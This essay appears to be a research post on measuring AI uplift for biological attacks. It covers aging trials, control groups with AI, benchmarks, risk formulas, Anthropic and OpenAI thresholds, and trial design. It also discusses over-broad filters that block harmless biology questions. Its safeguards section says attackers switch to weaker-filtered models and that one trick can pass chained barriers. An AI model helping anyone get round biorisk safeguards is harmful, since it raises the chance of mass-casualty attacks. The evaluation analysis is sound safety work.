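Rainfall records are useful because next year's weather will probably fall within the range of past years. AI has no such stable range. Suppose a tool saves 10% of the time on a task in its first year, then 20%, 30% and 40% in the next three. Averaging these results gives a forecast of 25% for the fifth year, which would be sensible if they were fluctuations around a fixed average. But if they are a trend, the forecast should be 50%, and averaging in the older trials makes the forecast less accurate.

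Better models are only one reason measured uplift changes over time. Users also become more skilled, which tends to increase uplift. Measured uplift falls when people in the control group find other AI tools and do better without the trial's tool. A researcher who knows only that models have improved therefore can't be sure whether repeating an old trial would show a larger or smaller effect.

CGD found that 741 AI-related projects in the American Economic Association's registry were planned to last 11.3 months on average. Leading AI companies typically release more than three generations of their main models in that time. Some of the projects study older technology, so a new chatbot matters little to them. But the 11.3-month average leaves out part of the delay, since CGD notes that a trial can take two years or more from planning to the final measurements.

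Newsroom America reports that in METR's original data on AI progress, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete, measured by how long people take to do them, doubled every four months. At that pace, the length would grow about sevenfold during an average trial of 11.3 months.

Researchers can keep one version of a model throughout a trial, but then their result may apply to a model that few people still use. If they let the model change, the result combines the effects of different versions. Suppose a model cuts task time by 10% in the first half of a trial and its replacement cuts it by 30% in the second. The measured reduction will be about 20%, which is wrong for both models. The companies that run the models may also change their safety filters during the trial, so even a model with the same name can become more or less helpful.

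One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that people often confuse two questions. The first is how well people can use AI for a task now. The second, which usually matters more for safety, is how well they would do a few years after a model's release, when they have become much better at using AI. A trial can measure the first, but researchers have to forecast the second.

### When the control group has AI too

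CGD compares AI trials to an experiment that gives some people internet access in a country where everyone else is rapidly getting it anyway. The gap between the groups would shrink each year, even if the internet remained just as useful.

In the invented example below, 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with the researchers' tool. Some of the control group use a chatbot of their own. By the third year that chatbot has improved, while the researchers' tool has stayed the same.

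| | Control group using own chatbot | Success rate with own chatbot | Success rate of control group | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 35% | 21.5% | 18.5 points |
| Year 2 | 80% | 35% | 32% | 8 points |
| Year 3 | 80% | 45% | 40% | 0 points |

The trial's tool is worth 20 percentage points compared with no AI in all three years. But by the third year, the trial measures the effect of giving people one extra tool when most of them already have AI. A result of zero is then correct for a government deciding whether to buy the tool, but it would badly underestimate what AI does for people. CGD raises this problem for farming advice. Economists might spend a year testing an AI adviser, only for the next general-purpose chatbot to give better advice.

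Whether AI use in the control group is a flaw depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A company choosing between two tools should let the control group keep the AI it normally uses. An AI developer that wants to know how much AI as a whole has increased a risk needs a comparison group without AI, and such groups are becoming hard to recruit. METR announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that it would redesign its trial, partly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

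Even a strict ban on AI in the control group doesn't keep the control condition constant, because people may lose skills they no longer practise. Suppose a programming task takes eight hours by hand and four with AI, so AI doubles the programmer's speed. If the programmer relies on AI for two years and then needs twelve hours by hand, a new trial will find that AI triples their speed, although neither the AI nor the task has changed.

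### Would the laboratory result be different today?

Some readers took the lack of a clear benefit in Active Site's trial as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only from experience. Others thought the mid-2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published an analysis of the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks that partly supports the second view.

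Rodriguez and colleagues focused on one of the harder tasks. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection and the right method for combining them, which they could do at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task, so nearly all the failures seemed to happen at the laboratory bench.

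However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong combination of materials, and another four had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed.

| | Original analysis | Notebook analysis |
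|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Failed at the computer-based step | 4 | 31 |
| Could have succeeded at the bench | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't complete the task, 31 had therefore failed before the practical work, compared with four in the original analysis. The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for all 60, because people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. But the trial is much weaker evidence that practical skill is a barrier than it first appeared.

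Better advice on this step would not necessarily have produced a clear result. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded at the bench, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Four of the original 12 also completed the other core tasks. If the same proportion of the 25 had done so, about eight people with AI would have completed the full sequence, compared with five in the control group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a trial with about 77 people in each group.

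### Better advice and greater uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement could matter a great deal to novices, who often don't know which details an adviser needs.

These findings make greater uplift more likely, because bad advice had stopped many people from succeeding. But testing a model's answers doesn't measure what people do with them. A novice might ask a different follow-up question, ignore a correct answer or make a mistake at the bench. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices often failed to get correct answers that the models could have given them.

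The step Rodriguez and colleagues studied also suited AI especially well. They chose it because it was essential to success, they expected models to be able to help with it, and they could check the outcome. Models may improve faster on this step than on problems that a novice has to notice and describe at the bench. Testing new models on old mistakes also can't reveal mistakes that would arise later in the work, when a novice with better advice gets further than anyone did in 2025.

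A repeat of the trial would need a new control group, because people who use only the internet today might do better or worse than those in 2025, and nobody can work out that difference from the models' answers. Rodriguez and colleagues rightly conclude only that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

A finding that AI gives no clear help can go out of date with the next model, but a finding that it helps is likely to last longer. If the mid-2025 models had enabled many novices to finish the work, stronger models would probably do so too, as long as users could still get the same answers from them. Safeguards that block dangerous questions can weaken that conclusion, but developers can't do much to restrict a model that people have already downloaded.

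### Comparing a new model with an old one

Researchers can keep results up to date by comparing each new model with an earlier one. In a METR pilot, people who used Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. METR published the pilot as a research note, which goes through less review than its full reports.

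This design made recruitment easier. Because METR set the task, participants also could not withhold the tasks where AI would help most. Since everyone worked towards the same goal, the researchers could compare results directly without relying on forecasts of how long each task would take.

However, the speed-up measures only how much sooner the Fable 5 group matches the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. Suppose the script originally takes 100 minutes to run, and the Opus 4.6 group cuts this to 40 minutes after eight hours. The Fable 5 group reaches 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, and by the end it might have cut the run time to 38 minutes or to 10. The speed-up is 1.8 either way, but the newer model is much more valuable in the second case. The speed-up also counts only hours of active human work, so if an agent works alone for long periods, the result might take much longer than 4.4 hours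 to arrive.

To estimate the new model's uplift over no AI, which the pilot didn't measure, researchers could in principle multiply two results together:

Speed-up of new model over no AI = speed-up of new model over old model × speed-up of old model over no AI

If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slows them to 0.84 times their normal speed, Fable 5 makes them about 1.5 times as fast. METR's first trial found a slowdown of that size with older models, but it studied different people doing different tasks, so its result can't simply go into the formula. Both comparisons, Opus 4.6 against no AI and Fable 5 against Opus 4.6, need to cover the same kind of people and work.

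Errors also build up when researchers link several comparisons. Suppose three successive models each give a speed-up of 1.8 over the one before, and the 95% interval for each estimate extends by a factor of 1.3 in either direction. The combined speed-up is about 5.8, and if the errors are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 3.7 to 9.2. Researchers also have to run each comparison while both models are still available.

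Comparing each new model only with the previous one could be dangerous in safety decisions. If each model makes an attacker 1.2 times as productive as the last one did, a developer might reasonably call each increase small, but after six models the attacker would be about three times as productive. To detect the total increase, a developer has to compare every release with the same baseline, such as an old model or a group without AI.

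Two models may also compare differently on a fixed task than in normal work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and developers using it went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, until July 1. The rate at which their projects accepted their code barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 also brought no reliable increase, whereas starting to use a coding agent at all raised output much more.

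These findings are compatible with the pilot's. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, so developers may have lost less when they switched. A project can also accept code only as fast as its reviewers can check it, and some of the code accepted in those weeks may have been written before the order. The study was observational, so other changes could have hidden an effect. Still, it suggests that if a model makes one programming task 1.8 times as fast, a company shouldn't expect 1.8 times as much finished work.

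### Can benchmark scores carry an old result forward?

Trials are slow, but developers can test a new model on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) within days of finishing it. If uplift rose predictably with benchmark scores, they could use the new score to update an old trial's result.

According to a METR post by one of the people behind Active Site's trial, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. Someone relying on that score might have expected novices with AI to do much better in the laboratory that summer than they did.

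One high score and one disappointing trial are too little evidence to conclude that benchmarks are useless for predicting uplift. Researchers have to measure how scores relate to uplift, which requires trials of several models on the same task. Suppose a model that scores 40% on a benchmark gives an uplift of 5 percentage points, and one that scores 60% gives 15. A straight line through these results predicts 25 points for a model that scores 80%, but two trials are too few to establish that the relationship is linear.

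The notebook analysis gives a reason to expect gains to level off as models improve. When only 29 of 60 people had a workable plan, better advice on materials and methods could have greatly increased the number of successes. But if all 60 had a workable plan and 41% succeeded at the bench, about 25 would finish, however high the models scored on choosing materials. Only a model that also helped with the practical work could raise that number, and a written benchmark might not measure that ability.

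There is a similar gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in real office work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The test measured what models do alone, so it doesn't rule out large uplift for people who use them.

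This may be partly because benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models more easily on such tasks, so scores may rise faster on them than on other tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's latest tests included some work that depends on judgement, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of uplift in choosing research projects would therefore need a benchmark that tests similar judgement.

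Even a suitable benchmark can extend a trial's result to newer models only if other conditions hold. New users must be about as good as the trial's participants at drawing out a model's abilities, and they must have similar access to it. The control condition must stay the same, or researchers must measure it again. The same step must also remain the main obstacle, because if models solve it, a score that used to predict uplift well may stop predicting it.

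The benchmark also has to stay hard enough to show differences between models. If a model answers 98% of the questions correctly, its successor can gain only two percentage points, however much better it is. Researchers can add harder questions, but then they need a way to put old and new scores on one scale. METR has extended its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues write that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

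CGD suggests that researchers could plan for gradual changes, such as a steady fall in the cost of using a model of a given ability, but expects much more difficulty with sudden ones, such as the arrival of models that users can speak to. A trial of a text chatbot among people who struggle to read might find no benefit, and no score on a written test would predict what happens when the same people can ask their questions aloud.

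## What can a trial say about the chance of a catastrophic attack?

Even a trial of the latest model measures only part of the risk of an attack. The expected number of successful attacks in a given period is the product of three quantities:

Expected successful attacks = people who try × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds

A laboratory trial provides evidence about only the third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. That evidence is partial because participants carry out some of the steps an attacker would need and skip others. In a hypothetical baseline, 20 people try over ten years, each makes 1.5 attempts on average, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.03, so the chance of at least one is about 3%. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number rises to 0.042.

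AI could also change the other two quantities. Someone who would have dismissed the idea might try if a chatbot made it look feasible, and a cheaper attempt could leave an attacker with money for another. If AI multiplied all three quantities by 1.4, the expected number would be about 0.082, nearly three times the baseline, but a perfect trial would still measure a gain of 1.4 times. The number of people who try could also fall, for instance if potential attackers fear that an AI company will read their conversations and call the police.

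The formula includes the number of attacks but not how much harm each one does. AI could make a successful attack more harmful, and a trial with harmless materials can't measure that either.

Developers have published little that would fill in the missing numbers. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 formally models the risk from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally.

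### The most dangerous few

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success underestimates the risk when people who try more often are also more likely to succeed. Suppose 100 people try to carry out an attack. Ninety-nine of them make one attempt each, with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The last is trained and patient, and makes four attempts with a 5% chance each. The expected number of successes is 0.01 from the ninety-nine and 0.2 from the one, who therefore accounts for about 95% of the risk. The averages across all 100 people, 1.03 attempts and a 0.06% chance of success, would give a total of only 0.06.

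If AI doubles the ninety-nine novices' chance of success, the expected number of attacks rises by 0.01. If it raises the skilled person's chance from 5% to 6%, the expected number rises by 0.04. A trial with novices would measure the first increase and miss the second, which is four times as large.

A larger group of volunteers would not help much. If one volunteer in a thousand had this person's skill and persistence, a random group of 77 would have about a 7% chance of including one, and nobody could distinguish that person's success from luck. An attacker may also keep trying for years, much longer than the trial lasts.

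Some evidence suggests that skilled people try to use AI in this way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the radio station WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, attributed some of this activity to "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, The New York Times). If Weber is right, a trial with undergraduates does not test the kind of people behind at least some of the threat.

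We can't use these cases to estimate how many people try, because Anthropic selected its most notable ones and no company can count misuse it doesn't notice.

### What does a null result rule out?

A trial that finds no clear effect is evidence against effects outside its confidence interval, but any effect inside the interval remains plausible. In Active Site's trial, the main outcome was completing all three core tasks, and the interval for its risk ratio was 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI, compared with 6.6% in the control group. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices like its participants five or ten times as likely to complete the tasks, but the models could have doubled their chances.

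Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. They later calculated from the control group's actual success rate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3.

An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The trial had only a 36% chance (its power) of detecting an effect this large. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part. These calculations treat 6.6% as the true success rate without AI, although it comes from only five successes. Now that the results are known, the confidence interval is the better guide to the size of the effect, but the low power means a null result was likely even if AI nearly doubled the success rate.

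A trial of this size also can't measure the very small probabilities that matter for a catastrophe. If none of the 77 people with AI had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3.8%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 38 successes among a thousand people who tried.

### From single steps to a whole attack

Small gains at each step can multiply into a large overall gain. If an attack has five necessary steps, and AI makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the overall chance of success rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. This holds only if the steps are independent, meaning that passing one step doesn't change a person's chance of passing the next.

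The table starts by assuming that AI raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Extra successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps at all five independent steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 | 1,368 |
| AI doesn't help at the fifth step | 3.1% | 12.0% | 3.8 | 888 |
| AI doesn't help at the fifth step, where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds | 0.006% | 0.024% | 3.8 | 2 |
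| AI helps at all five steps, but anyone who passes one passes all | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 2,000 |

In the third row, AI adds almost no successes because it doesn't affect one hard step, even though the ratio is still 3.8. Reporting only the ratio would hide this bottleneck. The last row has the smallest ratio but the most extra successes, because anyone who passes the first step can finish the attack.

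Real steps probably fall between full independence and the last row. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely. Three independent gains of that size would multiply to about 2.9, but they estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for completing the three core tasks. One likely reason is that the same people tend to do well at several tasks. AI may also have helped less with those three tasks than with a typical one.

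Uncertainty grows in the same way. The credible interval for a typical task ran from 0.74 to 2.62. If the effect were the same at all five steps, the interval for the overall ratio would run from 0.22 to 123. If the effect varied from step to step, high and low values would partly cancel out and the range would be narrower, but still too wide to treat 5.4 as a forecast.

### Do trials overstate or understate the danger?

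Some critics argue that trials exaggerate the danger because they leave out the hardest parts of an attack. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) cites virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. An attacker must also want to cause mass death, which very few people do.

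Other critics think trials understate how dangerous AI is. Participants in Active Site's trial had only eight weeks, many of them used AI poorly, and the models are now out of date. Hong and colleagues add that their result doesn't cover AI connected to specialised tools or laboratory automation.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that treating the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case is good evidence that a determined person can acquire practical skills alone, although growing viruses takes different skills. But it is weak evidence about uplift from AI. If determined people can learn the skills without AI, their chance of success was already higher than the sceptics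 assume, and AI has less to add.

Both groups of critics can be right, because their objections affect different parts of the formula. Suppose one person in ten could acquire the laboratory and materials, with or without AI. A rise in success from 6.6% to 17% in the trial would then correspond to one from 0.66% to 1.7% in the real world. The ratio is unchanged, but the number of extra successes is a tenth as large. Intent affects the number of people who try. Poor use of AI, short trials and old models mostly affect the ratio, and all three probably make the trial's ratio too low.

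The calculation changes if AI also helps with acquisition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a planning trial in which teams reported the least uplift in acquisition and production. That gives the sceptics some support, though the teams were judging their own plans. Ho and Berg also point out that many people already have access to suitable facilities. The missing steps are no obstacle for these people, who are also more likely than most to have the practical skills.

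### How defenders and attackers react

AI companies, suppliers and the police respond to new threats. No laboratory trial includes this general equilibrium effect, because nobody in a trial tries to stop the participants.

The risk can therefore fall even when the uplift is large. If AI doubles the success rate from one attempt in a thousand to two, and suppliers respond with checks that stop 60% of attempts, the final rate is 0.8 in a thousand. But attackers can use a new model on the day of its release, while suppliers may need months to improve their checks, so the risk could rise before it falls.

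Companies that make DNA to order already screen customers' requests. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that an update to the screening software raised the detection of AI-designed toxins to about 97%, but this is a secondary summary, so the figure deserves some caution. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards based on the misuse it detected and, in some cases, shared intelligence with the authorities.

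In computer security, defenders can use the same models as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model as better at finding and fixing software weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gives defenders time to repair their systems, but OpenAI warns that the advantage may shrink. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, which can reach millions of machines overnight.

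Attackers react too, for example by moving to a model with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. If one company's filter stops 90% of attackers, but three-quarters of those it stops find an equally capable model elsewhere, the number of attackers with AI help falls by only 22.5%.

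OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so it puts barriers along the whole chain. The effects of these barriers can multiply, as an attacker's small gains at each step do. Three independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts let through one in eight. But if the trick that gets an attempt past one barrier also gets it past the others, half of all attempts get through.

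### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic has acted on trial results that fell below its own threshold for serious concern. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high on a weapons-planning task as people with only the internet. Ho and Berg report that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the control group's score, which puzzled them because the control group scored 25%, and five times that would be 125%. Anthropic still activated stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

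Ho and Berg thought the evidence for real danger was weak, but the precaution was largely justified. The available tests couldn't show that the model was safe either.

By 2026, Anthropic had one threshold for models that can help with known weapons and another for models that can replace the few specialists able to develop new ones. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the first. In June it judged that the model fell just short of the second, mainly because the model was weak at producing original ideas and at strategic judgement. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive results from short tests, because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

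A model that helps specialists raises the risk in the formula for attacks, whether or not it can replace them. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that an earlier version of the threshold referred to help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but a trial that showed a large uplift for experts would be less direct evidence that a model meets the new threshold. Anthropic still restricted how much the public version of Mythos 5 helps with advanced biology.

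Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same two conclusions. The biology experts who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a zero. No expert gave it the top score, which stands for the help of a world-leading expert.

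Anthropic also repeated its exercise on defending crops. In June, two of the three generalist pairs had beaten every plant-disease specialist, and Anthropic had called the exercise its strongest single sign that a model might be near the new-weapons threshold. The repeat used five biologists, each paired with an AI expert, and this time the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. The newer model was at least as capable overall, so the reversal probably reflects the small number of pairs.

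An outside review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed that threshold, but criticised how Anthropic reached its conclusion. The reviewers said Anthropic relied heavily on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated biology test understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had done so for other risks.

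The reviewers' agreement adds only a little confidence in the conclusion, because they worked from the evidence Anthropic chose to publish. Their criticism of the automated test is more informative. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 already matched top American specialists on that test, so it might have surpassed them with a larger budget. But the test covers only one part of designing biological sequences, and a higher score wouldn't remove the weaknesses in judgement that both Anthropic and its experts described.

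### OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biology and chemistry but not "Critical", a level that includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

The decision relied mostly on tests of the models alone. Four tests covered laboratory problems and practical know-how, and the models passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of them. OpenAI thinks that two of those three may have become too easy to reveal differences between models. The models stayed below every threshold on three tests of biological design, which were intended to detect Critical ability. OpenAI set a high threshold on one of these design tests because errors compound across steps, so one unreliable step can make a whole project fail.

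OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory uplift studies might change it. A study would have to be precise to justify a lower rating. Another result like Active Site's, which did not rule out a 2.6-fold gain, could hardly show that the models give novices no meaningful help.

SecureBio tested the largest model before release with OpenAI's filters switched off. Its experts found meaningful uplift for people who already had expertise, though the model still needed human input because its judgement was poor. This finding supports OpenAI's caution, but it concerns experts, and the High threshold is about novices. Neither SecureBio's review nor OpenAI's tests compared people with and without the model, so they can't show how much it raises anyone's chance of success.

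### When is precaution reasonable?

A developer doesn't need proof of uplift to justify a safeguard. It needs the expected benefit to exceed the cost:

Expected benefit = chance that the uplift is real × extra attacks expected if it is × harm per attack × share that the safeguard prevents

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model adds 0.01 expected attacks a year, each attack would do $1 trillion of harm, and a filter would prevent half of them. The filter is worth $1 billion a year, even though the uplift probably isn't real. If the model would add only 0.0001 attacks a year, the filter is worth $10 million. No trial can determine which figure is closer to the truth, because the number of extra attacks depends on how many people try.

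Precaution is easier to defend when a developer can reverse it. A company can loosen a filter after a reassuring trial, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

This reasoning doesn't justify every restriction, even when the possible harm is very large, because restrictions can also lead to deaths. A filter that blocks a vaccine researcher may slow work that would limit the damage from an attack or a natural outbreak. That loss belongs in the same calculation as the harm the filter might prevent.

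Safeguards already hinder legitimate users. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends users to a weaker model. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards can interfere with harmless use, and lets users retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

Dangerous questions are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. GPT-5.6 responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts in SecureBio's test. If its rates on safe and dangerous prompts held for ten million harmless questions and ten dangerous ones, the safeguards would wrongly block about 100,000 harmless questions and stop six or seven dangerous ones. Developers can reduce wrongful blocks by giving vetted researchers fuller access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but vetting takes time and may exclude people without a well-known employer.

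Safeguards also have to be switched on to reduce risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A risk assessment that assumed full coverage during those months would have been too optimistic, even if the trials behind it were good.

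*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers keep their main thresholds but add warning levels below them, based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to building a weapon. These levels would suit laboratory trials, in which many people complete single steps but few finish the whole sequence. But a developer would need to know which obstacles matter most.

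## How should uplift trials be designed?

No trial can measure everything a decision depends on, but researchers can choose a design that reduces the error that matters most. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people about running uplift trials and sorted their answers into ten difficulties and nine remedies.

The difficulties include unrealistic tasks, unsuitable control groups, participants' uneven skill with AI, cheating, and results that nobody can compare with later ones. One interviewee's team noticed that the model in its experiment had started refusing requests it used to answer, although its name hadn't changed. Another interviewee complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. A third warned that AI that doesn't help with one way of misusing biology may still help with others.

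The interviewees suggested that organisations share tasks and agree on standard control conditions. They also proposed lending participants laptops that block chatbots, and letting them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty. AI agents could test the tasks before humans do, to find the ones that don't work.

Some remedies make other problems worse. Bonuses for success encourage volunteers to try as hard as a real attacker might, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat. These opinions come from 16 experienced people, only one of whom worked at an AI company, and Paskov and colleagues didn't test whether the remedies work.

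### Choosing sites

Researchers often run a trial wherever a partner is willing, then ask where else the result applies. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) instead start from the policy decision that the trial will inform. Their example is a programme in Bangladesh that taught rural families to receive money from migrant relatives by mobile phone. The first trial covered one migration route, between the capital and a poor, distant district, which researchers had chosen partly because it looked promising. Officials then had to decide whether to offer the training on many other routes.

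Gechter and colleagues choose the sites whose results would most improve those decisions. These tend to be typical sites, because a result from an unusual place reveals little about the others. New evidence is also most valuable for places where officials are unsure whether the programme is worth its cost.

In Gechter and colleagues' calculations for Bangladesh, choosing the worst pair of sites produced only about 13% of the benefit of choosing the best pair. Choosing a single site at random produced almost none, since that site could easily be unusual. Picking the one or two most promising sites and applying their average result everywhere did more harm than good. However, the researchers scored every method with the same statistical model they had used to find the best sites, so these figures are predictions, and nobody has observed the gains in practice.

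Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, propose a method that needs less prior knowledge. Researchers measure how different each pair of sites is, then choose k trial sites to make this sum as small as possible:

Total distance = Σ (distance from each target site to its nearest trial site)

Suppose a company wants to predict the effect of an AI tool at five offices, where junior staff make up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90% of developers. If the distance between two offices is the difference in these percentages, the total distance from a trial at the 30% office to all five offices is 20 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 60 = 100. For a trial at the 90% office, where the tool might look best, the total is 260. If the company can afford two trials, it could use both offices and predict each office's result from the nearer trial,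 which reduces the total to 40, the lowest possible for two sites.

The two methods can select different sites, as they do when choosing one of 41 routes in Bangladesh. When each selects two routes, the pair from Gechter and colleagues' method ranks 455th of 820 by the distance measure, but its total distance is only 17% above the minimum. Many pairs are therefore nearly as good as the best one by this measure, and avoiding very unusual sites may matter more than finding the best pair.

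Both methods require researchers to judge which differences between sites matter. They can get this wrong even with detailed data. In Opower's trials, detailed data on households failed to predict where the company's letters about energy use would work. The best site may also refuse to take part, so researchers should record which sites refused and why.

### Running the same trial in several places

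If researchers agree on one treatment and one set of measures, they can run a trial in several places and estimate how much the effect varies between them. Gechter and colleagues mention six coordinated trials of remote teaching during the pandemic and a business-skills programme tested in six Balkan countries.

Spreading the same participants over more sites can make the average much more accurate. Suppose the true effect varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the whole sample is large enough for a standard error of 5. The typical error in estimating the average across all sites is:

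√(10² ÷ number of trial sites + 5²)

This is 11.2 points with one site and 6.7 with five, if the trial sites are a fair sample. Researchers can also roughly estimate the 10-point variation from five sites, which is impossible with only one.

Each site has fixed costs, however, such as hiring staff and getting permission, so more sites mean fewer participants on a given budget. In Gechter and colleagues' calculations, the benefit began to fall at the fifth or sixth site in Bangladesh and at the third in Pakistan.

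### Testing the version that people will really get

A typical trial compares a group that gets no programme with a group that gets the best version of it. The economist John List recommends adding a third group, which gets the version that is feasible at scale. Al Ubaydli and List (2024), in *Will It Scale*, call this "option C thinking". They describe a smart thermostat that failed to save the expected energy because most customers undid its power-saving settings. A trial that let customers choose their own settings could have revealed this before the product went on sale.

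Researchers don't always need a separate group. When List and colleagues opened an experimental preschool near Chicago, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally work in such a district. This gave them a few excellent teachers and many ordinary ones, so they could compare the results.

CGD suggests that the third group in an AI trial could use a cheaper model, or one that runs on most phones. In Sierra Leone, a third group could have used the Gemini tutor without a monitor in each school.

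Splitting 300 people into three groups of 100 instead of two groups of 150 makes the confidence interval for each comparison about 22% wider. Al Ubaydli and List also worry that more expensive trials will favour famous researchers at rich universities. Their examples are mostly failures they explained afterwards, so we can't tell how often researchers would predict the right problem. List has since developed the idea into a formal model, but BFI's *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (2026) describes that work as theoretical.

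### Separating current use from skilled use

A trial can also estimate what people would achieve if they were better at using AI. Researchers divide participants into four groups, with or without AI and with or without training. Here is an invented result:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Training | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

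The uplift is 8 points for people as they are now and 18 for trained users. A researcher who trained only the AI group would compare 30% with 10% and report 20 points. The extra 2 points come from what the course itself taught about the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends training both groups for this reason.

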